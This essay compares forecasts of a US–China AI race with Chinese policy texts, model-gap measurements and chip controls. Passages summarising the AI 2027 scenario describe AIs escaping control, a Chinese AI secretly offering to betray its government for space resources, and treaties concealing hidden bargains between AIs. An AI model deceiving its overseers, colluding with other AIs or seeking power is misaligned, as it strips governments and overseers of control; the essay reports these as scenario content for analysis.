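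Lee's more general claim, that the winner would be whoever put AI to use fastest, survived outside the scenarios. Graylin argues that advantage moves from building the best model to deploying AI across an economy. Transformer quotes David Sacks, the investor who became President Trump's AI adviser, defining victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". Both views resemble Lee's only in outline, and Sacks wants America to win the way Lee expected China to.

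Lee also hoped that the two countries would share research and learn from each other's response to lost jobs. *AI 2027* includes job losses, and 10,000 people protest in Washington in 2026, but each country deals with the problem alone. Both endings introduce a basic income, which Lee opposed. The scenario gives more space to cooperation on safety. China proposes talks on arms control in August 2027 and a pause in November, when the general secretary offers large concessions. OpenBrain's executives argue that the president should not stop while he is winning.

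In the slower ending of *AI 2027*, diplomats consider a joint research project like the physics laboratory CERN, or an inspection agency like the one for nuclear energy, which Dafoe had also discussed. They do nothing at first, because neither government wants to look weak or trusts the other's inspectors. According to *AI 2027*, inspectors could probably check an agreement, for example through tamper-proof devices attached to chips. *AI 2027* also stresses that its story is a forecast and not a recommendation. In both endings the two countries later sign a treaty, but their AIs work out the terms, and each treaty hides a second bargain between the AIs.

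The scenario also leaves out the Commission's caution about cutting ties with China. The Commission wanted "targeted disentanglement" and stressed that most Chinese students who took doctorates in America stayed. In the scenario, security clearances push some foreigners out of OpenBrain in May 2027, along with staff who worry about AI safety and might talk to the press. The one spy who remains is not a Chinese national, which the Commission might have taken as support for its view that sending Chinese researchers away would be a poor defence.

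In *2034*, India intervenes to stop the war between the United States and China, but no third country has a similar role in most of the AGI scenarios. In *AI 2027*, India joins a summit, and in the slower ending other countries eventually enter a world government that the United States controls. *2054* is the exception, since Ackerman and Stavridis kept a world of several powers in which private groups also matter. India could change the outcome in *2034* because cyber weapons were cheap enough for a middle-sized power to develop in secret. If AGI depends on an enormous concentration of chips, a third country cannot do the same with a clever weapon alone.

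The academic models did not specify the racers' nationality, and some of the early fear about AGI inside companies had nothing to do with China. Kokotajlo and colleagues quote an old email from Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI to Elon Musk and Sam Altman, released in a lawsuit between the two men. In it, Sutskever said he shared Musk's fear of an "AGI dictatorship" under Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind in London.

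In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain starts out in "twin arms races", one against the Chinese company DeepCent and one against other American companies. The domestic race fades as OpenBrain pulls ahead, and in the slowdown ending the president puts a stop to it. In the 2013 model from "Racing to the Precipice", having fewer racers usually makes a race safer, but more enmity between them makes it more dangerous, and two governments may feel far more enmity than rival companies do.

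### AI that speeds up AI research

The largest new element in the AGI scenarios is that AI systems take over discovery in AI from people. Lee believed that the age of discovery was over, while in the scenarios it continues. The Commission wrote that advances in AI build on one another, but it was thinking of people using AI tools.

The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". Aschenbrenner quotes the passage at the start of his chapter on superintelligence. It is the best documented borrowing in his essay, and Good's paper has nothing to do with China. Bostrom's book rests on the same possibility, and Dafoe listed it in 2018 among the ways progress might suddenly speed up. Kokotajlo's 2021 story stopped just before he expected the explosion to happen.

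Kokotajlo and colleagues divide the intelligence explosion into steps. In early 2026 AI makes OpenBrain's algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast as they otherwise would. This rises to 3 times in January 2027, 4 in March, 10 in June and 25 in August. By September about 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are working at 50 times human speed, but overall progress is only about 50 times faster because they have to wait for computers to run their experiments. In Aschenbrenner's scenario, according to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, going from AGI to vastly superhuman AI takes roughly one year.

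Several of the inherited assumptions depend on the idea that AI will do AI research and speed it up. A lead of two months matters only if research is fast enough to make years of progress in that time. Withholding chips matters more when the researchers are AI systems that run on chips. In the scenario, human brilliance can no longer make up for a shortage of compute, as it had when the Chinese company DeepSeek produced strong models cheaply. A stolen model is worth more if it can help build the next one.

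The explosion also has limits, according to an appendix to the scenario. If ordinary research would run into diminishing returns after 5 to 10 years, AI working 100 times as fast would do so after 18 to 36 days. A rival a few months behind would reach the same limits soon afterwards, so the leader could make a small lead permanent only by using it quickly, on weapons, sabotage or a treaty, before the rival caught up. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang saw the danger in this and singled out fully automated AI research as the kind of project a rival would most want to stop.

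AI systems also become parties to the contest, with aims of their own. Bostrom had written about machines that escape control, and Kokotajlo had planned such an ending in 2021, but neither Lee nor the Commission took up the idea, and in *2034* people make all the important decisions. In *AI 2027*, intelligence officials fear that a rogue American AI might ally itself with a foreign enemy. *AI 2027* compares such an AI to Hernán Cortés, who escaped from the Aztec capital and returned to destroy it with an army mostly of the Aztecs' local enemies. In the slower ending, the Chinese AI changes sides. It secretly offers to betray Beijing in exchange for a share of the resources in space, and the American AI reports the offer to the White House, which accepts the deal.

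## Was China pursuing what American writers said it was?

Chinese documents support the American claim that China wanted to be at or near the top in AI, but they give much less support to the bolder claims about AGI. In 2017 Schmidt said that China meant to dominate the industries of AI by 2030, and the Commission later thought China wanted to lead the world in AI and might succeed. Altman reportedly told officials that China had already begun a Manhattan Project for AGI. In *AI 2027*, Beijing gathers its best researchers and most of its new chips into one national project. Arguments about both kinds of claim usually go back to two phrases in the 2017 AI plan.

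### "The" leading centre or "a" leading centre

The plan's goal was for China to become 世界主要人工智能创新中心 by 2030. Most of this translates easily as "world AI innovation centre", but 主要 can mean "main" or "major". Chinese has no words for "the" and "a", so an English translator has to decide whether the phrase allows for more than one such centre.

DigiChina's four translators rendered the goal as becoming "the world's primary AI innovation center". But one of the four, Elsa Kania, wrote in the commentary that Creemers and colleagues published with the translation that China wanted to become a "premier innovation center". CSET's *China's Advanced AI Research* describes the goal as making China "the world's leading AI power", which is much more than a centre of innovation. The Chinese government's own English also varies. Xinhua, the state news agency, used both "a major global AI innovation center"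 and "the world's major AI innovation center" in *China accelerates AI development to build AI innovation center* (2024).

The rest of the plan supports both readings. The drafters hoped China would reach "world-leading levels," which several countries could do at once. But they also wanted it to occupy the "commanding heights" of AI technology and lead the world in new trends, which suggests they would not have been content with a place among equals. Most likely, they wanted China to be in the first rank and hoped it would be first. The choice between "the" and "a" gets more attention than it deserves, because a government would adopt nearly the same policies for either goal.

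### One mention of general AI

The dispute over AGI concerns 通用人工智能 (literally "general artificial intelligence"), the usual Chinese term for AGI. Because 通用 can also mean "general-purpose", officials may use the term for any AI that does many kinds of task instead of one. Kyle Chan reports in *Does China care about AGI?* (2026) that the term appears only once in the 2017 plan, in a passing call for research on "data-driven" mathematical models and theories of it. It does not appear in the plan's goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030.

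In a LessWrong discussion titled *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, one participant linked to an article whose title denies that the drafters set AGI as a goal. The article argues that "general-purpose artificial intelligence" is the better translation of the Chinese term. The participant added that even the English term "artificial general intelligence" implies only a machine that can work in many fields, not one that beats people at every mental task.

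William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, who study Chinese science at CSET, told Mercy Kuo in an interview for *The Diplomat* that the Chinese term meant the same as AGI from the start. Ben Goertzel popularized "AGI" in the early 2000s, and his colleague Pei Wang proposed the Chinese term for the same idea. Goertzel preferred Wang's word order, "general artificial intelligence", but kept "AGI" because he thought people might misread "GAI". Hannas and Chang's team has read thousands of Chinese documents on AI and finds that writers use the Chinese and English terms interchangeably, often putting "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese.

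This is good evidence about how the term arose and how people who write about AI generally use it, but it doesn't settle what a particular official meant. Heide, in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, notes that the right translation depends on context, and quotes the state-run *Economic Daily*, which defined the term as an AI system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". In 2023 the Party's newspaper, *People's Daily*, explained the term by contrasting it with specialized AI, which can do only particular tasks. Chan takes this as support for the modest meaning. But the same article calls general AI "strong AI" and describes a system that generalizes as people do and solves new problems creatively, which sounds a lot like AGI.

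The translation hardly matters for the 2017 plan, at least. Even if the drafters meant AGI, they listed its mathematics as one of many research topics, and a government racing to build AGI would probably have written more than a phrase about it.

### How such plans work

Creemers compared Chinese policymaking to a champagne pyramid. The top glass holds the main problem the leadership sees in the current period, which in 2017 was the gap between people's material needs and the country's productivity. It overflows into lesser problems at each level below, all of which officials have to deal with. He thought this had produced "a Santa's list" of goals in the AI plan, with little explanation of how to reach them except by spending money. Some phrases were there only to keep the peace between departments. The mention of general AI could be one, though Creemers did not say so.

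Departments also had their own reasons for wanting a plan. In the same commentary, Paul Triolo and Graham Webster argued that the Ministry of Science and Technology, which was losing influence, was clearly behind the plan. It linked AI to nearly every other science programme and gave the ministry a new office to promote the work. The industry ministry then wrote a three-year plan for 2018 to 2020. In DigiChina's *Translation*, that plan shifts the emphasis to manufacturing, the industry ministry's own area.

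The spending followed the same pattern. In ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate from 2025 on whether China is racing to AGI, the "Skeptic" points out that China's much-advertised AI "megaproject" cost about $300 million and paid for dozens of small research projects, with no giant computing cluster. The industry ministry later included AGI in a call for proposals, alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. The ministry wanted data centres with 1,024 graphics processors by 2025, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

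Provinces and cities compete too. Matthew Johnson's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025), written for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, lists many of their programmes. In December 2023, Inner Mongolia held a "general AI" competition that attracted over 120 companies. A few days later, Anhui hosted one with more than 300 teams, and some winners could get subsidies worth millions if they set up in the province. Johnson counts these competitions as steps towards AGI. They also look like attempts to attract companies with a fashionable phrase, which provinces would do whatever Beijing thought about AGI.

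This competition can be wasteful. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes how local governments hurried to build data centres to meet official targets, often without checking whether the power grid could supply them or whether anyone needed them. Much of what happened under the plan was local officials acting separately on the same slogan, rather than the single programme directed from the top that many foreigners imagine.

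Creemers also warned against dismissing the plans as paperwork, because officials use political capital to draft them and spend a great deal of money carrying them out. A national plan shows companies, banks and local governments what the leadership will reward, but it is a poor guide to whether the leadership has one specific goal.

### From general AI to "AI+"

In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, the Party's Politburo, a body of 24 senior leaders, called for attention to the development of general AI. Heide says this was the first time a Politburo statement had promoted it, and sees a clear shift towards the approach of companies like OpenAI and DeepMind. Within weeks, Beijing's city government published measures to pool computing power for makers of large models, a need it called "urgent". The measures also covered training data, new algorithms and research on making AI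 systems follow human intentions.

But national policy then moved towards using AI rather than inventing it. Kong and Li (2026), in *From "Digital Foundations" to "AI Everywhere"*, trace the "AI+" initiative to the government's 2024 work report. In August 2025 the State Council turned it into a detailed policy for using AI in science, industry, consumer goods and public services. The target is for new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach a penetration rate of over 70 percent by 2027 and over 90 percent by 2030. Chan compares the policy with "Internet+", a 2015 programme that encouraged the whole economy to use the internet, and finds no direct mention of AGI in the policy. Xi Jinping did not use the term at the Politburo's April 2025 study session on AI either.

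AGI appeared again in March 2026 in the 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets out government policy to 2030. In one sentence, the plan calls for the country to encourage several kinds of AI, including agents and robots, and to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls this the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI, which seems to conflict with the phrase in the 2017 plan. On LessWrong, one participant argued that a five-year plan matters more because officials' promotions usually depend on its priorities. If so, even this brief mention may lead provinces to start more AGI programmes.

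AI as a whole received much more attention than in the previous plan. Martin Chorzempa, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, counted 52 mentions, up from six. He also found the drafters' references to "fierce international competition" and winning "the strategic initiative" strikingly similar to the American government's AI plan. This language is evidence that Chinese leaders see AI as a contest.

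Still, the drafters used their strongest words for other things. They called for "decisive breakthroughs" in key technologies and for "extraordinary measures", which Chan says they aimed particularly at semiconductors, but they wrote only "explore" for AGI. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* takes this brief, careful wording as a sign that Beijing is still mainly interested in near-term applications, and notes that many phrases come almost unchanged from the AI+ policy. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* also finds that the plan prioritizes wide adoption.

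### What Chinese companies say

Some Chinese companies are openly trying to build AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that "our destination is AGI", using the English abbreviation, so the term is not a translation. Zhang Peng, who runs Zhipu, said his company existed to find out what AGI ultimately is. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, went further in the autumn of 2025, calling AGI a certainty and only a starting point for superintelligence that improves itself. This is close to the central idea of the American scenarios.

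Not everyone in the industry agrees. Robin Li, the head of Baidu, has said that today's best AI is far from AGI and that nobody yet knows how to get there. According to Chan, even the enthusiasts tend to expect AGI later than American executives do, and they worry less about coming second. At an AGI summit at Tsinghua University in January 2026, Yao Shunyu, who had moved from OpenAI to Tencent, argued that once someone has shown that an approach works, Chinese teams can copy it quickly and sometimes do better. People who believe this have less reason to cut corners than the racers in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where only the first to finish wins anything.

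It is harder to judge whether the government shares the companies' ambitions. Liang met both Xi and the premier, Li Qiang, in early 2025, soon after DeepSeek became famous. ChinaTalk's Believer takes the meetings as recognition of Liang's aims. The Skeptic replies that the government's next work report promised support for large models and AI-equipped phones and computers but no push for AGI, and that hardware companies such as Huawei had the best seats at the meeting with Xi. Even without its own AGI programme, the government could benefit from a private one by stepping in if a company came close to AGI. Graylin concedes that it can step in when vital interests are at stake.

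### An article in the army's newspaper

The clearest Chinese discussion of AGI in the American sense comes from the armed forces. *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025) appeared on 21 January 2025 in the *PLA Daily*, the official newspaper of the People's Liberation Army. Rong and Hu both work at China's National Defense University, and Hu Xiaofeng, who held the rank of major general, designed the army's first large computer wargaming system. They gave the Chinese term once and then used the English "AGI", which the newspaper's editors explained as intelligence on a par with that of humans.

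Rong and Hu argue that AI will do more than improve existing weapons, because AGI would speed up science itself. They say it might also make wars more likely. Better intelligence should reduce the miscalculations that start some wars, but it could make leaders overconfident, and if AGI strongly favours the attacker, the best defence is to strike first. They doubt whether people could control a system cleverer than themselves, and want human oversight to continue. They end by warning of the need to prepare for a surprise attack by an adversary that has AGI.

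This shows that at least two well-placed military scholars took AGI seriously and saw it as a danger as much as an opportunity, but not that the army is building it. The article appeared on page 7, in a long-running column on future warfare, and its English translator found no follow-up. Later military writing focused on practical matters such as procurement and how to use DeepSeek's models. Janes, the defence publisher, likewise reports that the 15th Five-Year Plan gives priority to AI, uncrewed vehicles and information networks for the armed forces. Secret military work could look different. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argued in 2025 that there was little evidence of a Chinese state effort to build AGI, admitted that he could not see into the defence sector.

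### Is AGI central to Beijing's strategy?

Johnson argues that China is pursuing AGI. He thinks Chinese leaders see frontier research and the wide use of AI as two parts of one strategy, since wide use brings growth and public support while research brings independence from foreign technology. In his view, then, their emphasis on applications does not show that they are indifferent to AGI. He cites Xi's 2018 call for scientists to enter the "uncharted zones" of AI and his 2025 instruction to "seize the decisive opportunity". He also lists state-backed bodies such as the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020 to build agents with human-like abilities.

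Johnson's general point about diffusion is sound, and the Beijing institute is real evidence that some public money goes to AGI. But he overinterprets much of his other evidence. He writes that Xi's 2018 speech "presupposed AGI ambitions even if the term itself was not used". By that standard, any call for advanced research is evidence of AGI ambitions. He also cites a June 2025 industry ministry meeting where officials wanted to coordinate "general large models" with "industry-specific" ones. The contrast suggests that by "general" they meant useful in many industries. Rong and Hu's translator likewise objects that most of Johnson's evidence fits general-purpose AI better than AGI.

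Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution in Washington, thinks Chinese leaders see AI as a powerful general-purpose technology. Nobody "won" the internet, he writes, and Beijing expects the gains from AI to go similarly to whoever uses it best over time. He adds that many people in China doubt that current methods will lead to AGI soon. In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke report the same doubts among most of the government's influential advisers. According to AEI (2025), Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University said at a CNAS event that if he were Xi and listened to American laboratories' predictions, he would find even a slim American lead almost intolerable, and he wondered why relations were not already worse. One possible explanation is that Xi, too, did not believe the predictions.

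Chan has the better case on the public evidence. China is competing hard in AI and some of its companies want AGI, but the government has shown no sign of racing to reach it first. His case is strongest against the claim that China is sprinting toward AGI. It is weaker as evidence of what Beijing wants in 20 years, since a government pursuing AGI patiently might do nearly everything China is doing now.

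### What would tell the two views apart

Chan suggests three signs that would show Beijing had begun to race: importing as many H200 chips as possible from the American company Nvidia, taking over data centres to create one central pool of compute, and stopping companies from publishing their best models for anyone to download. By February 2026 Beijing had done none of these. It was limiting chip imports to help Chinese chipmakers, which makes little sense for a government that expects AGI within two or three years. ChinaTalk's writers would also look for a change in how Chinese leaders talk.

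In the 15th Five-Year Plan, the government promises to continue a national network that pools computing power and to explore very large clusters. Schaefer explains the network as a way to get more out of scarce chips by sending work to idle data centres, and the drafters also want to make compute cheaper for small and medium-sized firms. Stronger evidence of a central AGI project would be the state giving most of the pooled capacity to one laboratory for one enormous training run.

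The evidence from open models is less clear than it was. In Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of China's main AI conference that summer, the heads of Chinese laboratories report no government pressure to close their models. But the press reported that Beijing was considering limits on exporting the most advanced ones. Such limits could mean that Beijing had started to see these models as strategic assets, or only that it wanted leverage in negotiations over American chip controls.

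All of these signs are based on the assumption that AGI will come from ever larger training runs, but some Chinese researchers are trying other routes. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes a city where institutes expose AI to real-world problems as a step towards general AI. In ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Zhang Peng of Zhipu imagines giving a model "hands and feet" so that it can act in the world and learn from the results. If that works, putting AI into factories and hospitals would be part of the search for AGI, and anyone looking only for giant clusters would miss it. Better evidence would be how much money these institutes receive and whether their results improve.

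The Chinese government can concentrate its efforts when it thinks something is vital. In April 2026 Kyle Chan (2026) told a House of Representatives committee that China was running a "Manhattan Project-like program" to make its own chips. A government that wanted AGI but was short of chips would also have to start with chips, so the lack of a similar program for AGI does not prove that the Chinese government doesn't want it. It will be easier to tell once China can make enough advanced chips, because the government will then have to decide whether to spread them across the economy or give them to a few laboratories.

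## What decides the lead, and how long a lead lasts

Whether Beijing should spread its chips across the economy or give them to a few laboratories depends on what puts a country ahead in AI, and early writers disagreed about that. Lee thought it was data and determined entrepreneurs. The Commission thought it was chips and government coordination, Bostrom thought it was getting there first, and Ding, in his later work, thought it was spreading the technology widely. The two governments still act on different answers. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), written for the bank's clients, describes the US as betting that the most capable models will bring a lasting strategic advantage, and China as betting that adoption and scale will matter more.

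### How far behind China is

The usual way to measure the gap is to take a new Chinese model, find the first American model that scored as well, and count the months between them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Since 2023, American companies have built every model at the top of the index. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

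In May 2026 Epoch AI published a smaller figure for a different comparison, estimating that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. People often quote this as the gap between the countries because most of the best open models are Chinese, but OpenAI and Google also release some open models, and Chinese companies keep some of theirs closed. The estimate is also rough. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored about 152 in April. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out three days later, scored about 158, but Epoch's ranges of likely scores for the two overlap.

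CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reported in the same month that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task, as if models were students and tasks were exam questions. A lead of 400 points on this scale means ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek 800, so GPT-5.5 had roughly 14 times the odds.

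DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of only about two months, and the difference from CAISI's estimate comes mostly from the choice of tests. On three sets of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek solved 96 or 97 percent and GPT-5.5 solved 96 to 100 percent. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, DeepSeek scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI is hardly a neutral party, but it chose its tests before it saw the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's scores to check that it was running the model properly.

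The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured only hacking skills. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compared Chinese open models with earlier American ones on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks. One of the networks needs a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, matched a four-month-old American model on the short tasks and one almost seven months old on the networks. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI warned against drawing conclusions about other abilities from these results. CAISI (2026) tested GLM-5.2 separately and also found it four months behind on cyber tasks, but about six months behind overall.

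The gap did not keep narrowing in later results. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the two institutes jointly found that Moonshot's next model beat GLM-5.2 at hacking but was far behind the leading American models. On 16 October, in an entry on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, two of the group's researchers put the best open model six to seven months behind on a new cyber index. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported an estimate that the general gap might grow to nine months.

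Newspapers often give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look much smaller. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of 6 percent for June, down from 9 percent in May. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gave a figure of about 3 percent. But the 8 points that separated open and closed models on Epoch's index were also only about 5 percent of the leader's score, and they amounted to four months of progress. Tom's Hardware gives scores of 65 and 47 for the best American and Chinese models on another index, a shortfall of 28 percent. These percentages depend on how the testers built the scale.

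The estimates in months are probably wrong too, with errors in both directions. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap looks almost half as large on public tests as on private ones, presumably because developers can prepare for public tests. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, objects that CAISI and Epoch test coding with very simple software, although developers train their models to work inside much better tools. AISI also thought it had slightly underestimated the open models. Six or seven months seems the best single estimate for late 2026, and none of the broad indexes ranks a Chinese model first.

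### The forecasts

With these measurements, one can check the dated forecasts.

| Forecast or goal | Best evidence now | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Lee: China–US split of 60–40 in internet AI by 2023 | TikTok won about 170 million American users, but the next big product, ChatGPT, was American | Not decidable |
| Lee: 30–70 in business AI by 2023 | American companies kept a lead, but nobody has measured its size | Not decidable |
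| Lee: 80–20 in perception AI by 2023 | Chinese firms did well in American government tests of face recognition, which is only part of the wave | Not decidable |
| Lee: 50–50 in autonomous AI by 2023 | By 2026 Americans led in self-driving software and China in making robots in quantity | Not decidable |
| The Commission: armed forces and intelligence agencies "AI-ready" by 2025 | In January 2026 the defence secretary was still ordering the armed forces to become "AI-first" and to open up their data | Missed |
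| The Commission: China could become the leader within ten years (2031) | China about six or seven months behind, with five years left | Not decidable |
| China: in step with the advanced level worldwide by 2020 | The first Chinese language models as large as OpenAI's GPT-3 came about a year after it; the plan named no measure | Not decidable |
| China: core AI industry over 150 billion RMB by 2020 | Chinese estimates from about 150 to about 300 billion | Met |
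| China: core AI industry over 400 billion RMB by 2025 | Official figure of over 1.2 trillion | Met |
| China: some technologies and applications at a world-leading level by 2025 | Most of the best open-weight models; large-scale production of humanoid robots | Met |
| China: major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025 | Respected work on making models more efficient, but no agreement on what counts as a breakthrough | Not decidable |

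Lee never defined a point of strength, so nobody can score his splits, though the directions look reasonable. He expected American companies to stay ahead in business AI, and they did. China's industry targets are easy to check but show little, because Chinese officials and analysts decide which companies count as the "core" industry. In 2025, by their count, the industry had already passed its 2030 goal of 1 trillion RMB, while the best Chinese models were still behind. Schmidt's 2017 reading of the plan, that the Chinese would be "better than us" by 2025, was wrong.

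The clearest test the Commission set for itself was whether the Pentagon became ready for AI, which required people with basic digital skills as well as software. The Pentagon failed that test. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon had not worked out who belonged to its AI workforce. The commissioners warned that China could catch up if trends continued, so if it has not done so by 2031, that may be because Washington took some of their advice.

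In 2023 Lee founded 01.AI, a Beijing company that builds language models. In March 2025, two months after DeepSeek became famous, he told Reuters that he had previously thought China was six to nine months behind in everything. He now thought it was about three months behind in some core technologies and ahead in a few areas. He said American chip sanctions caused short-term trouble but forced Chinese companies to innovate. His three-month estimate was optimistic, since it was a little shorter than the smallest gap Epoch has recorded, though he applied it only to some technologies.

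The history of Lee's company, 01.AI, is evidence against his argument in *AI Superpowers* that more compute hardly helps past a certain threshold. 01.AI had good engineers, a famous founder and access to Chinese data, but it ran out of the money needed for compute. By early 2025 it had given up training the very largest models, which Lee said only the biggest companies could afford, and it went on to sell services built on DeepSeek's models.

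### Data against compute

Lee's case for data concerned programs that learn a single task, for which the company with the most customers has the best records. A large language model learns by predicting the next word in an enormous amount of text, most of it from the public internet, and can then do many tasks. From 2020 researchers found that these models improved fairly predictably as they grew larger and trained on more text, which takes more compute. Laboratories in any country could collect much the same text, so the number of chips a company could afford mattered much more than its customers' records.

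Chinese companies have far fewer chips than American ones. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls them "compute-poor" and estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. *China's AI runs on American chips*, published by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and worries about AI risk, puts total American compute at roughly 16 times China's. The *AI 2027* scenario put the ratio at seven to one, so by the 80,000 Hours estimate China is further behind than the scenario supposed.

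Compute doesn't decide everything, or the gap in models would surely be larger than half a year. Epoch roughly estimates that OpenAI used about 11 times as much training compute for GPT-5, released in August 2025, as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, which came out less than six months later and scored almost as well (148 against 150). It also estimates that Elon Musk's xAI used more than seven times as much for Grok 4 as OpenAI did for GPT-5, yet Grok 4 scored 147. A company can waste compute, and a follower can reach a known level with much less than the leader needed, which helps explain why the gap isn't larger.

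Data still matters, but in a form Lee did not expect. In distillation, developers train a model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all accused Chinese laboratories of doing this on a large scale, sometimes through networks of disguised accounts. Chan told Congress that distillation helps only up to a point, and that Chinese laboratories also publish real innovations that American researchers recognize. But distillation means that some of the most useful data available to Chinese developers comes from American models rather than Chinese consumers.

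Lee was closer to the truth about entrepreneurs. He described Chinese founders copying each other's ideas quickly and competing on price, and Chinese AI companies do both. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Businessweek test in which seven models built the same online coffee shop, most with every function working. It cost $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5, $11.91 with Moonshot's Kimi K3 and $4.08 with a model from Alibaba, though a cheap OpenAI model did it for $4.35. The founder of a San Francisco start-up cut his monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 by moving mostly to a Chinese model, but said he would use Anthropic if cost were no problem. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

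The Commission was right about chips, but later events give less support to its belief that government had to organize the effort. The commissioners had wanted $32 billion of federal spending on AI research by 2026. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest about $650 billion that year, Chan testified, while Alibaba, one of China's largest investors in AI, planned to invest $53 billion over three years. American companies kept their lead with private money. The Chinese state did much more organizing. HBS AI Institute's *The AI Race Goes Global*, which summarizes a working paper by Hao Chen and Meg Rithmire, counts over 2,000 government funds that invest in industries such as chips and robots, but China is still behind in both chips and models.

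Government may matter more for electricity, which is not one of Lee's four ingredients. New data centres need a lot of it, and JPMorganChase's analysts think the United States has a widening energy gap with China that limits how much its hardware advantage can help it.

### What the chip controls did

Washington began restricting China's access to AI chips in October 2022, aiming to turn the American lead in hardware into a lead in AI. Chan thinks the controls have slowed Chinese laboratories in the near term by making large amounts of compute hard to get. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* also says the controls keep China's computing power far below America's, and notes that the heads of Chinese AI companies repeatedly name compute as a main limit on their ability to compete. These executives are in a position to know, but a chip shortage is also a convenient excuse for a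 weak model.

The controls also pushed China to make its own chips. Nvidia had over 90 percent of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023, and by 2025 Chinese companies had 41 percent. Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its newest chips in 2026, and Chinese factories planned to increase advanced production fivefold. The factories cannot buy the best lithography machines, so they pass each wafer through older machines several times, which spoils many chips and raises the cost of the rest. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* says the software for Chinese chips is unreliable and poorly documented, so developers will probably prefer Western chips for at least a few more years. Chan concludes that the controls slow China now but may speed up its chip industry later.

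Chinese laboratories also learned to use computing power more efficiently. Many of their models use only a small part of their network for each word, and DeepSeek found a way for a model to look back over a long text using fewer computing resources. Supporters and critics of the controls can both use this evidence. The shortage of chips clearly encouraged such work, but American laboratories want efficiency too, and a company with both efficient methods and plenty of chips would do better.

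The gap shrank from its widest point of 14 months while the controls were in force, though it might have closed altogether without them. Chinese companies got around the controls by smuggling chips, renting computers in other Asian countries and distilling American models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* calls the benefit of following closely "drafting", after the cyclist who rides in another's slipstream. It estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting.

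A better test may have begun in the autumn of 2026, when American officials tightened the rules on renting out chips. Zhipu reportedly delayed its releases because it had lost access to some chips. But American companies strengthened their defences against distillation at about the same time. If the gap now grows to nine months, as Tom's Hardware thinks possible, the wider gap would not show which change had caused it.

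### Whether a lead lasts

Jeffrey Ding thinks that a lead of a few months in the best models hardly matters. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that general-purpose technologies take decades to raise productivity, and that the gains come from many ordinary industries. In his view, the country that gains most is the one that spreads the technology fastest, which requires large numbers of competent engineers more than a few brilliant ones. He argues against the common theory that a country rises by dominating a new industry early and collecting the profits while its rivals catch up.

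Ding's evidence comes from three industrial revolutions. Britain pulled ahead in the first because it had many mechanics who could put iron machinery into ordinary workshops, even though France had excellent scientists. In the late 19th century, Germany led in the new chemical industry, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. Ding credits American machine tools and interchangeable parts, and the colleges that trained mechanical engineers to use them. In the 1980s, Japan led in consumer electronics and took a large share of the chip market, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. It didn't, Ding argues, because the United States trained more software engineers and spread computers more widely.

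The theory rests on only three cases. In the third, the United States also invented most of the important technology, so that case can't show that diffusion matters more than invention. Ding concedes that the theory explains less about national security than about growth.

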